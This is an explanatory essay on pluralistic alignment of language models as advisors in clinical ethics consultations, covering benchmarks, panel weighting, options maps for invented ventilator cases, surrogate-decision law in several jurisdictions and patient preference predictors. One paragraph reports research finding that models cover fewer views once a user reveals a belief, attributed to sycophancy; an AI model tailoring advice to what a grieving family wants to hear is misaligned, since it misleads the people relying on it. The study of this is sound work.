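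Suppose an 80-year-old man has lost the capacity to make decisions after a stroke, and his daughter asks whether he should have a feeding tube. An Overton response would give the case for placing the tube, for offering food by hand for comfort, and for trying the tube for a month. If the daughter adds that her father hated depending on anyone, a steerable model would base its answer on that. A distributional model might recommend the tube in 60% of conversations because 60% of surveyed doctors would recommend it.

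The Overton form is the closest to an options map, although a map must also fit the individual patient. Steering suits substituted judgment because both involve reasoning from someone else's values. The daughter probably needs both. She should first see all the defensible options, and then which ones her father's remarks support or count against.

Steering works best when it draws on what the patient actually said. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a broad attribute invites stereotypes, and a model told only that a patient is Catholic may do worse than one told nothing. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) propose measuring how far the model's ordinary answers are from independent evidence of what the group thinks, then measuring again after steering. Steering has succeeded only if the gap shrinks. If a model recommends every possible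 treatment because the patient is Catholic, steering has moved it away from Catholic teaching, which lets patients forgo excessively burdensome treatment.

### Why advice should not match the spread of opinion

Distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a population does, makes sense for simulating a survey, but it makes the advice for any one patient depend on chance. If 60% of doctors favor the feeding tube and the rest oppose it, a model that matched them would give two daughters with identical cases opposite advice 48% of the time, and neither would know that her answer was picked at random. Always giving the majority's answer would make the advice consistent, but the number of doctors who favor a tube is not evidence of what the patient wanted.

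The spread indicates how contested a question is. An ethicist who learns that doctors split 14 to 11 on a case should be slower to call one side unreasonable. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) found that language models tend to repeat one answer even where physicians disagree, so a chatbot's apparent confidence won't reveal such a split.

Anyone who reports a split in opinion should also say who was asked. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other favor an option. A model that swaps the two groups' views still predicts the overall 50–50 split perfectly. If the groups were intensive-care doctors and parents of children on ventilators, the model would misrepresent both groups even though its overall prediction was correct.

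### How the technical proposals work

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built the best-known system that attempts all three forms. They took a small open model and trained copies of it further on text from different communities. This produced six "community models", based on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment, and a larger main model then uses the comments in one of three ways:

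- For an Overton answer, it reads all six and summarizes them in one response.
- For a steered answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and writes a response based on it.
- For a distributional answer, it works out how likely it would be to choose each possible answer after reading each comment. The system then averages the six results, weighting each community by its share of the population.

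Developers don't need to retrain the main model, and they can add a community by training one more small model. In the original tests, which used general moral and political questions, the method raised coverage of the relevant values by 68.5% on average.

The result was different for health questions. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 13,601 short situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions, compiled by filtering existing surveys and collections of moral dilemmas for health content. In the Overton part, each of 1,649 situations comes with a list of relevant values, about seven on average. For "abstain from vaccination", the list includes health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. A second program checks, sentence by sentence, which of these values the model's response expresses. Modular Pluralism scored lower than the same main model with a simple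 added instruction to reflect diverse views, and usually lower than the model with no added instruction.

Some of the loss seems to happen in the summary. The six comments together covered about 48% of the listed values, but the final responses from the standard chat models covered only 15% to 25%. Shetty and colleagues attribute the poor performance mainly to the main model's bias toward comments in certain positions. Length also matters, because a longer answer has more chances to mention a value. ChatGPT's responses averaged 11.6 sentences with the simple instruction and 5.2 with Modular Pluralism, which covered slightly more values per sentence.

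*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed communities with personas invented for each case. One model reads the situation and creates six personas, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stake in the outcome. One is a "Public Health Steward" who reasons as a utilitarian and speaks for public health systems. A second model writes a comment as each persona, and the main model combines the comments as in Modular Pluralism. This suits hospital cases better, because disputes about a ventilator rarely follow the divisions in American news media. Most of the gain came from the first few personas. In one test, coverage was 38.0% with one persona, 43.7% with three and 44.3% with six.

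With ChatGPT as the main model, the role-driven steering method reflected the requested perspective only 65% of the time, even though the questions had just two or three possible answers. A daughter relying on it for substituted judgment would want it to be right far more often.

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) selects the six values most relevant to a question from a list of 31 that includes benevolence, tradition, Confucianism and karma. For each one, it adjusts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with that value while the model writes a comment. A main model then merges the six comments.

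The table shows each method's coverage of the listed values on VITAL, in percent. The "Instruction" column shows the results of a simple request for diverse views, which the two later papers left out of their comparisons.

| Main model | No instruction | Instruction | Modular Pluralism | Role-driven | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
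| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

The role-driven method beat the simple instruction with only three of the seven main models. VISPA beat the simple instruction with all seven, but by less than four points with five of them. Every main model is small or dates from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Still, they suggest that a hospital should try a well-written instruction before it pays for anything more elaborate.

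Another approach is to train a single model to give a range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small model trained this way, which needs no community models or separate summarizer.

### What the scores leave out

VITAL rewards a response for expressing a value, even if the response doesn't help anyone decide. "Autonomy matters here, and so does health" would score on two values without helping a family choose. Some items also have little to do with hospital care. Human reviewers judged about 80% of a sample to be health-related, and their doubtful cases included "smoking weed as an adult". Another item, "donating a kidney when i have only one", is hardly a contested question, since the donor would be left with no kidney and an advisor should warn against it.

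Wu and Bodhwani separate two measures that a good test would report together. Coverage is the share of supported views that appear in the response. Validity is the share of views in the response that have support. If a case has four defensible options and the advisor lists those four plus four that no hospital would offer, the response has 100% coverage but only 50% validity. It would get full marks on a test of coverage alone, even though a parent reading it would have to work out which four options to ignore.

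Mentioning a topic is also easier than conveying a point of view. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews written by people and by models, and found that the models covered the topics readers raised much better than the readers' perspectives on them. In an ethics consultation, a model might similarly mention suffering but omit the nurse's argument that suctioning distresses the baby every two hours.

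*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark in which 1,208 people, chosen to represent the US population, rated how well responses from eight models represented their own views on 60 questions. The benchmark groups people with similar opinions and counts a group as covered if its ratings pass a threshold. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. This is a better measure than counting values, because the people who hold a view judge whether the model has stated it properly. However, a general sample contains few people who have cared for a ventilated child. Wu and Bodhwani found only four eligible studies of Overton pluralism, and all four used a general population as the reference.

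None of these tests followed a patient, a family or a consultation, so they can't show whether the facts in a response were right for the patient, whether the hospital could provide the options, or whether anyone understood their choices better afterward.

### Which views belong on the map

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They allow for further restrictions, such as safety rules. Popularity is a poor test at the bedside. Hiding a diagnosis from a capable patient to spare her distress would not be acceptable even if many people approved of it. An options map for a Jehovah's Witness who objects to blood transfusion has to include treatment without blood, even though few people share that objection. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that pluralism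 needs bounds and that a system should not present every preference someone expresses. Choosing those bounds is hard, and there are four main candidates.

The law rules out some options. This limit is fairly clear, but it varies by state, and some lawful choices are still wrong. If an option is missing only because it is illegal, the advisor should say so, because the family may otherwise assume that doctors consider it harmful.

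Professional consensus is a better guide to what is ethically acceptable. ASBH expects consultants to keep their contributions consistent with the bioethics literature, professional codes and hospital policy. But members of a profession can share a bias, so the advisor should exclude an option for conflicting with consensus only when it can name the standard that rules the option out. If professionals merely tend to dislike an option, the advisor should include it along with their reasons against it.

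The patient's tradition mostly affects how much weight each reason gets. It can also add options that the staff would have missed, such as waiting to remove a ventilator until a relative arrives to say the proper prayers. Staff should ask which parts of the tradition matter to this patient, since people who share a religion often disagree about medicine. An infant has no convictions yet, so any tradition in the discussion is his parents' and matters as part of their view of what is good for him.

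Institutional doctrine limits what a given hospital will provide, and Catholic hospitals are the clearest US example. The US Catholic bishops' *Ethical and Religious Directives for Catholic Health Care Services* (2025) requires Catholic health services to adopt its rules as policy and make compliance a condition of employment. The news site Zeale reports that Minnesota's bishops made the new edition binding in their dioceses in February 2026. ASBH holds that consultants in faith-based hospitals should work consistently with the relevant doctrine.

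Under the directives, a patient may forgo treatment that offers no reasonable hope of benefit, or that imposes an excessive burden or expense. The patient or surrogate, informed by medical advice, makes the final judgment about benefit and burden. The rules on food and water are stricter. In principle, the hospital must provide tube feeding even to a permanently unresponsive patient who could live indefinitely with it. Tube feeding becomes optional when it can't reasonably be expected to prolong life, or when it would be excessively burdensome or cause significant physical discomfort. For the same patient, a Catholic hospital's map could therefore include stopping a ventilator but not stopping tube feeding, while a secular hospital's map might include both.

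An advisor run by a Catholic hospital can reasonably follow these rules, but it would mislead families if it presented the shorter list as complete. The directives make disclosure awkward. Consent discussions must cover "reasonable and morally legitimate alternatives", which gives staff a reason to leave out the others. Professionals may not refer a patient elsewhere to obtain a forbidden intervention, yet they should facilitate a safe transfer to a provider the patient has chosen independently. But a family cannot choose another hospital to obtain an option it has never heard of. The advisor could say that the hospital follows Catholic directives, that these exclude some options other hospitals may offer, and that the family can seek an outside opinion or ask for a transfer. Giving this information does not arrange a forbidden intervention, though some bishops might still object.

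A hospital that steers an advisor toward its doctrine should test it on cases where the doctrine changes the answer. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that, in one field, models reached similar accuracy in their final answers even though they differed widely in how closely they followed an organization's way of reasoning. An advisor that never applied the Catholic distinction could get fifty routine ventilator cases right and still get the first feeding-tube case wrong.

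### Panels of several models

A hospital might try to avoid one model's bias by consulting a panel. The panel could consist of models from rival companies, or of one model playing several roles, as in the role-driven method. Either way, whoever sets up the panel makes some of the ethical choices before the first case arrives.

The first choice is which perspectives to include on the panel. Feng and colleagues' six default communities include no disability advocates, neonatal nurses or hospital chaplains. VISPA's list includes "spirituality" but no Catholic, Jewish or Islamic medical ethics. Wu and Bodhwani point out that later weighting cannot recover a perspective that no member represents. Commercial models may also agree because they were trained on much of the same text, so three matching answers may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

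The second choice is the weights. The usual formula for a combined answer is

P(y) = α₁P₁(y) + α₂P₂(y) + … + αₖPₖ(y),

where Pᵢ(y) is the probability that member i gives to answer y, and the weights α are zero or more and add up to 1. Suppose a panel is considering long-term ventilation for a child. The member playing an intensive-care doctor gives it a 30% chance of being the better course, the palliative-care nurse gives it 20%, and the parent of a ventilated child gives it 90%. With equal weights, the panel's figure is 47%. If someone replaces the doctor with a neonatologist and a neurologist who both say 30%, the figure falls to 42.5%. If the parent instead gets half the total weight in the original panel, it rises to 57.5%, and the panel now favors ventilation. No member has changed its mind.

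Population shares can't determine how much weight to give the views of doctors, nurses and parents on a ward, because these groups are not a sample of any population. Wu and Bodhwani note that protecting minorities, matching public opinion and helping the worst-off group can each justify different weights. Reporting only an average hides that choosing among these aims is a value judgment.

To build an options map, the panel's members can look for options and reasons that the others missed, without needing to vote. An ethicist can then merge duplicates, remove anything that falls outside the limits above, and keep a sound reason even if only one member offered it. The model that writes the final summary also needs checking, because the VITAL results suggest that a summarizer can lose much of what the members contributed.

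### An options map for an infant

In this invented case, Leo is four months old and has a severe, incurable neurological disease. He has been on a ventilator for five weeks, and two attempts to take him off it have failed. His doctors agree that he will always need one but are unsure how much he feels or understands. Two of his nurses think that continuing is hurting him. His parents are undecided and ask the hospital's AI advisor what they could do. After confirming the medical facts with the team, it might give them this:

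> You decide for Leo, with advice from his doctors, who consider all three of these plans medically appropriate. None can cure his disease. Under every plan, the team will treat pain and breathlessness, and you can hold him. The plans are in no special order. One plan is long-term ventilation. A surgeon would make an opening in Leo's neck for a breathing tube, and he would stay on a ventilator. He would probably live longer and might be able to come home. He would also need his airway suctioned day and night, and would probably have more hospital stays. You could decide later to stop. Another plan is to stop the ventilator. The team would remove the breathing tube at a time you choose. Leo would be free of the tube and the suctioning, and your family could be with him. He would probably die within hours or days, and would lose time that might have been good for him. His death could not be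 undone. Another plan is a three-week trial. Leo would keep his current tube while you and the team watch for signs you agree on now, such as whether he settles when held. You might learn more about what his life is like for him. He would have three more weeks of suctioning, and the answer might still be unclear. You could end the trial early. Nobody knows how much Leo feels. His neurologist can explain what the tests do and don't show. Some of his nurses worry that the suctioning distresses him, and you can ask them what they have seen. You may also want to meet a family whose child uses a ventilator at home, talk with the palliative-care team, and find out how much home nursing you would get. Until you decide, Leo will stay on the ventilator, and the team will check his comfort every day.

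The map leaves out curative surgery, because none exists, and giving Leo a drug to end his life, because US law forbids it. It includes the nurses' worry as an observation the parents can ask about. It also covers what happens if the parents don't decide.

### How the map could tilt

The order of the plans could favor one of them. An exhausted parent may read the first plan closely and skim the rest, or may assume that a trial listed in the middle is the sensible compromise. Shuffling the plans for each family would prevent a consistent bias across families, but it wouldn't help Leo's parents, who see only one order. The doctor could go through the plans in reverse at the next meeting, or put them side by side on one sheet. Order can also matter before the parents see anything, if the summarizer gives more weight to earlier comments. The hospital can run the case several times with the notes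 shuffled and keep every sound reason that appears in any run.

Wording can favor one option even when every fact is right. Many hospitals would call the second plan "comfort care", which suggests that the other two are uncomfortable and leaves out death. "Giving up" and "letting him go in peace" describe the same act, one with disapproval and the other with approval. The map above names each plan by what happens to the ventilator and includes comfort in all three. An advisor who reports that six in ten such children were alive after two years should also say that four in ten had died.

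A map can also be accurate but lopsided. Suppose the paragraph on ventilation described infections, blocked tubes, sleepless nights and lost jobs, while the one on stopping the ventilator had a single gentle sentence about saying goodbye. The parents would probably conclude that the advisor wanted them to stop. It helps if the advisor answers the same questions for every plan: what would happen, what Leo might gain, what he might lose, and whether the family could change course later. The paragraphs should be about the same length, but the advisor should not invent benefits to make them match. Sorensen and colleagues warn about false balance, in which a weak position looks as strong as its rival. If one plan has fewer points in its favor, the map should show that.

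Before the parents see the map, the neurologist, a nurse and someone from palliative care could each check whether it states their concern in words they would accept. This takes perhaps ten minutes. It borrows the idea behind Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark and fits ASBH's advice that summarizing each party's view can help balance a consultation.

The parents' question may also tilt the answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once a user's belief is revealed, and attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If Leo's mother writes "we could never give up on him", the advisor may give the case for stopping only a sentence. It could draft the list of plans from the medical facts alone and consider her remark afterward. It might then ask her what giving up would mean to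 her, and whether any of the three plans would feel like giving up.

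## Disputes with and between surrogates

Leo's parents could use an options map because the decision was theirs and they were making it together. Surrogates for adult patients are often in a harder position. A woman may have a brother with an equal legal claim who wants the opposite, or doctors who won't provide the treatment she asks for. The advisor then has to establish who may decide before it says much about the choice itself. The rules on this vary by country and, within the United States, by state.

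### How the law picks a surrogate

In the US, the agent a patient appointed in a power of attorney is normally the first choice of surrogate. A court can also appoint a guardian. If the patient has neither, most states let a relative or friend act as default surrogate. *Governor Evers Signs Next-of-Kin Legislation* (2026), a notice from the Wisconsin Hospital Association, cites an American Bar Association count of at least 46 states with such laws. Wisconsin adopted its own in March 2026.

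The newest model for these statutes is the *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)*, drafted by the Uniform Law Commission, a group of state-appointed lawyers who write laws for states to enact. Medical Futility Blog's *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025) reports that Delaware was the first state to enact it and Utah the second. States also pass variants of the act. Medical Futility Blog's *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's new law forbids withholding life-sustaining food and liquids unless the patient's advance directive specifically calls for it. A daughter there apparently can't stop a parent's tube feeding based on a conversation she remembers, so an advisor needs the text of the state's own law.

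Under the model act, the default surrogate comes from the highest of these classes that has someone available and willing to serve:

1. An adult whom the patient has named informally, for example by telling a nurse.
2. Her spouse or domestic partner, unless they have separated, one has filed for divorce, or the partner abandoned her more than a year ago.
3. An adult child or a parent.
4. A partner who has lived with her for at least a year.
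5. An adult brother or sister.
6. An adult grandchild or a grandparent.
7. Someone who has routinely helped her make decisions over the past six months.
8. An adult stepchild whom she helped raise and still sees.
9. Any other adult who has shown special care for her and knows her values.

A patient can remove a person from this list even if she lacks capacity. For example, if a woman with dementia clearly signals that she doesn't want her nephew deciding for her, he is disqualified.

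Children and parents are in the same class, so one patient may have four possible surrogates of equal rank. If they disagree, the doctor must follow the majority of those who have given their views, counting only people who the doctor reasonably believes are fulfilling a surrogate's duty. If they are evenly split, the doctor must make a reasonable effort to hear from class members who haven't spoken. If they are still tied, the state's other law on incapacity applies, which will often mean going to a guardianship court.

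The Delaware Code requires a surrogate to apply substituted judgment first and the patient's best interests second. When judging best interests, the surrogate must give primary weight to what the patient is communicating now, in words or otherwise. A son who insists on surgery because he can't face losing his mother is applying neither standard. The doctor may exclude his view when counting the views of his class of surrogates and, if no one else in that class is applying the standards, turn to the next class. The Uniform Law Commission suggests that a doctor considering turning to the next class may want to consult the hospital's ethics committee first.

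New York and California both depart from this scheme, in different ways. The New York State Senate's *Health care decisions for adult patients by surrogates* lists possible surrogates in order, from guardian through spouse, adult child, parent and sibling to close friend, and only one person serves. Under the New York State Senate's *Obligations of attending practitioner*, if anyone else on the list objects to the surrogate's decision and the parties can't resolve it, the practitioner must promptly refer the matter to an ethics review committee. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2994-M*, the committee has at least five members, including one with no ties to the hospital, and must let people connected with the case present their views. Its advice is not binding in most cases.

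New York also limits what an undisputed surrogate can do. Even with a good account of the patient's wishes, she can stop life-sustaining treatment only if two clinicians agree on the medical condition and the case meets one of two standards. The first is that treatment would be an extraordinary burden and the patient is permanently unconscious or likely to die within six months. The second is that the patient has an irreversible condition and treatment would cause so much suffering or other burden that it would reasonably be considered inhumane or extraordinarily burdensome.

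According to Public.Law's *Probate Code section 4712*, if a California patient chose nobody and has no guardian or conservator, the provider may choose a surrogate from among her partner, relatives and close friends without following a fixed ranking. The surrogate must have shown special care for the patient and know her values. A hospital can therefore choose a sister who visited every week over an estranged husband. The Uniform Law Commission rejected this approach because a surrogate is partly a check on the doctors, and doctors who pick the surrogate can pick one who agrees with them. The Commission also cites research suggesting that a fixed list matches most Americans' preferences fairly well, but concedes that it will suit some patients badly.

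In England and Wales, relatives do not normally decide. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires whoever is making the decision, usually the clinician in charge, to act in the patient's best interests. That test includes her past and present wishes, beliefs and values, so it covers much of what US lawyers call substituted judgment. The clinician must consult people close to her. The Medical Protection Society's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that a patient with nobody to consult may qualify for an independent advocate. A relative has authority to decide only if the patient gave him a lasting power of attorney or a court made him her deputy. Even then, an attorney can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allows it, and a deputy can't refuse it.

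The same quarrel between two adult children therefore takes a different course in each place.

| Where the patient is | What happens if her two children disagree |
|---|---|
| A state with the uniform act | The doctor seeks the views of others in the same class. If the split persists, other state law applies. |
| New York | One child is the surrogate. If the other's objection persists, it goes to the ethics review committee, and either can go to court. |
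| California | The provider may choose which child serves. |
| England and Wales | Clinicians consult both. A disagreement that talks or mediation can't resolve goes to the Court of Protection. |

### A daughter, a son and a ventilator

Irene is an invented patient, a 76-year-old widow in a state that has enacted the uniform act. Twelve days ago, a large stroke put her on a ventilator. Within about a week, the team will need to either replace the breathing tube in her mouth with one through her neck or stop ventilation. Her doctors expect that she would live with long-term ventilation, but would need full-time care and probably never speak again. They are unsure how much she would understand. Nobody has found an advance directive.

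Irene's daughter, Denise, remembers her saying, "Don't you ever leave me like that," after a visit to a neighbor in a nursing home two years ago. Last winter, Irene spent four days on a ventilator with pneumonia, and her son, Paul, remembers her telling him afterward that she would go through it all again for another summer with her grandchildren. Denise asks the hospital's AI advisor to confirm that her mother would want to stop.

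The advisor shouldn't confirm it yet. It should first ask whether anyone has tested what Irene can understand, because a stroke can take away speech but leave much of a person's comprehension intact. If she can reliably answer yes or no by squeezing a hand, she may be able to make some of this decision herself. Even if she can't, what she expresses now counts. The advisor should also ask what the neurologist expects in three months and when that forecast is likely to become more certain.

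Then it should ask who has authority to decide for Irene. She may have signed a document with a lawyer or during the pneumonia admission. Staff may also have asked her then who should speak for her, and if she said "Denise," even informally, Denise goes to the top of the list, which ends the tie. The advisor should also ask about other children and Irene's parents. A 97-year-old mother in another city would rank equally with Denise and Paul under the uniform act, and her view could break the tie. In New York she would rank below them.

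The remarks themselves need the closest examination. For each one, the advisor should ask for the exact wording, as best the person can recall it, who else heard it, what prompted it, and whether Irene ever said anything that pointed the other way. Denise's "like that" could refer to the neighbor's dementia, her loneliness, or her three years in bed. Paul's "it all" referred to four days on a machine followed by a full recovery. The two remarks may be compatible, since Irene might have accepted a ventilator for a short time to get back to her grandchildren but refused to live on one permanently.

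At this stage the advisor might tell Denise:

> What your mother said after visiting her neighbor matters, and the team should write it down, but I can't tell you that it settles the question. Your brother remembers her saying something different, and you may both be right, because she was talking about different situations. The law here gives you and him an equal say, so neither of you can decide this alone. The decision should be based on what she would choose, which may not be what either of you would choose for yourselves. It would help to ask the neurologist, with Paul in the room, whether she could ever again do the things she cared about. Until there is a decision, she will stay on the ventilator, and you can ask the team every day how they are keeping her comfortable.

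This response gives verdicts on authority and on the standard the children must apply. It leaves open whether Irene would accept the life her doctors describe and whose memory is better. There is a case for favoring either remark. The one Paul remembers is more recent, and by then Irene knew what a ventilator was like. The one Denise remembers concerns long-term dependence, which is much closer to what Irene now faces. An AI advisor can point this out, but it has no special insight into how Irene, whom it never met, would have ranked the two.

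It can also set out the remaining options: the neck tube, stopping, or the neck tube with a firm date for reconsidering. The third is a trial, which makes sense only if the doctors expect to learn something by the end of it. It fits both remarks and looks like a natural compromise, but if the neurologist says that three more months won't change the outlook, it just postpones the disagreement while Irene bears the burden.

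If Denise and Paul still disagree after hearing the same prognosis and each other's accounts, mediation is worth trying. The mediator should be someone outside the treating team, since the family may suspect the doctors of wanting to free up the bed. For entrenched conflicts, ASBH also suggests bringing in someone who understands the family's religious or cultural commitments, and looking for an outcome that lets each party keep their integrity even if they don't agree. Paul might be able to accept ending treatment if his sister stops calling him selfish and his children can visit first.

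Trials of support for surrogates have had disappointing results. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 randomized trials of family meetings, decision aids, and ethics or palliative-care consultations in intensive care, covering 3,678 patients and 2,777 surrogates. The interventions did not measurably reduce surrogates' depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. They also did not raise scores for the quality of decisions or communication, or change mortality. Patients who died had slightly shorter stays in intensive care, though the difference may be too small to matter.

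Only one of the trials, with 546 patients at seven US hospitals, enrolled people because staff had identified a conflict over treatment. The main reason to bring Denise and Paul together is to reach a decision that matches what the patient would have wanted, but none of the pooled outcomes measured this. An advisor can recommend a meeting as the fairest way to get both accounts heard, but shouldn't promise them that they will feel better afterward.

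A court becomes necessary if the split persists and nobody else in the class can break it. The dispute should also go to court if someone credibly alleges that a surrogate is acting for money or under pressure, or if one side wants to do something irreversible over the other's objection. In New York, a court can name anyone on the surrogate list, regardless of rank, if that would best accord with the patient's wishes, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2994-R*. In Texas, a relative on the statutory list who wants to challenge a treatment decision must apply for temporary guardianship. The advisor can identify the court and the type of application, and leave the rest to a lawyer. It should also say that Irene will probably stay on the ventilator while the case is pending. Because that delay gives Paul the outcome he wants, the hospital should ask for an early hearing.

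### When a surrogate demands treatment that staff think is wrong

Suppose Denise and Paul both want the ventilator to continue, and Irene's doctors refuse. ASBH's rule that patients can't demand treatment that isn't medically appropriate applies to surrogates too. But staff may judge a treatment inappropriate for two different reasons. It may be unable to do what the family hopes, as when a surrogate wants chest compressions for a patient whose heart can't restart. Or it may prolong the patient's life, but the staff think the result isn't worth the burden. A 2015 policy statement by the American Thoracic Society and four other critical-care societies reserves "futile" for the first kind of treatment and calls the second "potentially inappropriate," because the objection to it rests partly on values.

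Even when everyone on the ward calls a treatment "futile," an advisor should distinguish whether it can work from whether it is worth giving. If it can't work, a physician can explain that as a matter of fact. If it would work, whether to give it is a contested question, and the family needs to know how the hospital will settle it and how long they have.

Texas has the most detailed procedure for doing so. The Texas Legislature's *Health and Safety Code*, as amended in 2023, applies only when the patient is incompetent or can't communicate. If the attending physician refuses to honor the surrogate's decision, an ethics or medical committee must review the refusal, without that physician as a member, and the hospital must give life-sustaining treatment in the meantime. The steps are these:

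1. The hospital gives the surrogate written notice at least seven days before the committee meets. Before 2023 the minimum was 48 hours.
2. The surrogate may attend with the patient's spouse, parents and adult children and up to four other people, including a lawyer. She can explain her request and respond to what others say. The committee then deliberates in private.
3. The committee sends her a written decision with its reasons. If it sides with the physician, the hospital must try to find another physician or facility willing to provide the treatment.
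4. In some cases another facility will be more willing to accept the patient if he first has a breathing tube through the neck or a feeding tube into the stomach. If the procedure is medically sound and the hospital is able to do it, a physician must perform it, with the surrogate's consent, before the clock starts.
5. The hospital then continues treatment for 25 days, up from ten under the old law. After that, it no longer has to provide life-sustaining treatment. Comfort care continues, and so does tube feeding, with exceptions such as when it would hasten death.

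If a wife is notified on March 1 of a meeting on March 8, and on March 8 that the period is starting, she has until the end of April 2. She can ask a court for more time, but the judge may grant it only on finding a reasonable expectation that a provider willing to treat her husband will be found in that time. This leaves the committee's view of what is appropriate in place.

The 2023 amendments also limited what the committee may consider. It may not judge the patient's quality of life, and it may not consider a disability he had before admission unless the disability bears on whether the treatment is medically appropriate. It must consider five things, including the standard of care, the patient's clearly documented wishes, and whether treatment would cause severe physical pain "not outweighed by the benefit." It is hard to see how a committee could weigh pain against benefit without some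 view of what the patient's life is worth to him. The amendments give families more time and a better hearing, but the committee, whose members mostly work for the hospital, still has to make a value judgment.

New York law favors the surrogate more. If a surrogate directs treatment that the patient would probably die without, a hospital that objects must provide it until it transfers the patient or a court reviews the case. The law sets no time limit after which the hospital may stop.

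English law is unsettled. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled in the case of Mr. Barnor, whose hospital had treated withdrawing life-sustaining treatment as a clinical decision. He had died in February, before the Court of Protection could hear his case. According to Medical Futility Blog's *UK Hospitals Cannot Unilaterally Withdraw Life-sustaining Treatment on "Clinical Grounds"* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that every decision about an incapacitated adult must be made in the adult's best interests, and that disputes discussion or mediation can't resolve should go to the Court of Protection. But the Court of Protection can't compel a doctor to give treatment that the doctor considers clinically inappropriate, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* explains. A family could therefore win the argument about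 best interests and still find no doctor willing to give the treatment. The UK Supreme Court (2026) has listed the hospital's appeal for January 12 and 13, 2027.

An AI advisor should tell surrogates about their deadlines and rights early. A wife in Texas who spends her first week asking a chatbot whether the doctors are heartless loses time she could have used to collect her husband's records, call other hospitals and find a lawyer. The advisor can also help her explain why she wants the treatment. If she tells the committee, "He told me he wanted to be alive for the baby in June," its members can weigh that reason and may find a plan that the doctors could accept until June. If she says only that she wants everything done, the advisor should ask what she hopes "everything" will achieve. It should also tell her frankly what the doctors think continued treatment is doing to him.

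### Predicting what a patient would choose

Substituted judgment assumes that surrogates know what patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. Across about 19,500 pairs of answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than others, and earlier conversations about treatment preferences didn't help. Accuracy may differ in a real crisis, where surrogates may be more careful than on a questionnaire, or may be too upset to think about anyone's preferences but their own.

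The Patient Preference Predictor would supplement these guesses with predictions based on data about similar people. A year after the meta-analysis, the same three researchers tested a very crude version that applied a single rule to every patient. The rule recommended treatment if the patient had at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and recommended against it otherwise. It predicted patients' wishes about as accurately as relatives did.

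Critics object that a prediction from group data isn't a judgment about the individual patient. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose to address this objection by fine-tuning a language model on material from the patient, such as emails, social media posts and past treatment decisions, so that its answers reflect her values and way of reasoning. They suggest that the model might serve as a kind of "digital psychological twin."

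The paper argues that such a system is feasible and desirable, but doesn't report one in use. The writing it would draw on has obvious problems. Irene may never have mentioned medical care in her emails. People also write to reassure or amuse, and a woman who jokes to a friend that someone should shoot her before she ends up in a home has not given a treatment instruction. The patients who most need a predictor may also have written the least. One good safeguard would be to build the model while the patient still has capacity and let her correct it. The conversation involved in correcting it might help her family more than the model does.

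In *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations for Surrogate and Proxy Decisions*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of language models in this role. They invented 50 incapacitated patients who each faced an urgent decision, and wrote several value profiles for each, some as numerical rankings and some as short narratives. Given the case and a profile, the models recommended for or against the treatment. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. Scores were highest when the values came as a short free-text narrative, which suggests that relatives should record a patient's values as stories rather than on rating scales. Today's models would probably score higher. But because the patients were fictional, the experts could judge only whether a recommendation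 fitted the profile, not whether it matched what a real person wanted.

Suppose a good predictor did exist. Denise and Paul talk for an hour, and the ethicist comes away thinking it 60% likely that Irene would want to stop. A predictor that is right 75% of the time, whichever way the patient leans, says "stop." By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

(0.60 × 0.75) ÷ (0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

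If the predictor had predicted "continue," the figure would have fallen to 0.15 ÷ 0.45, or about 33%. So a moderately accurate predictor can change the figure substantially in either direction when a case is close.

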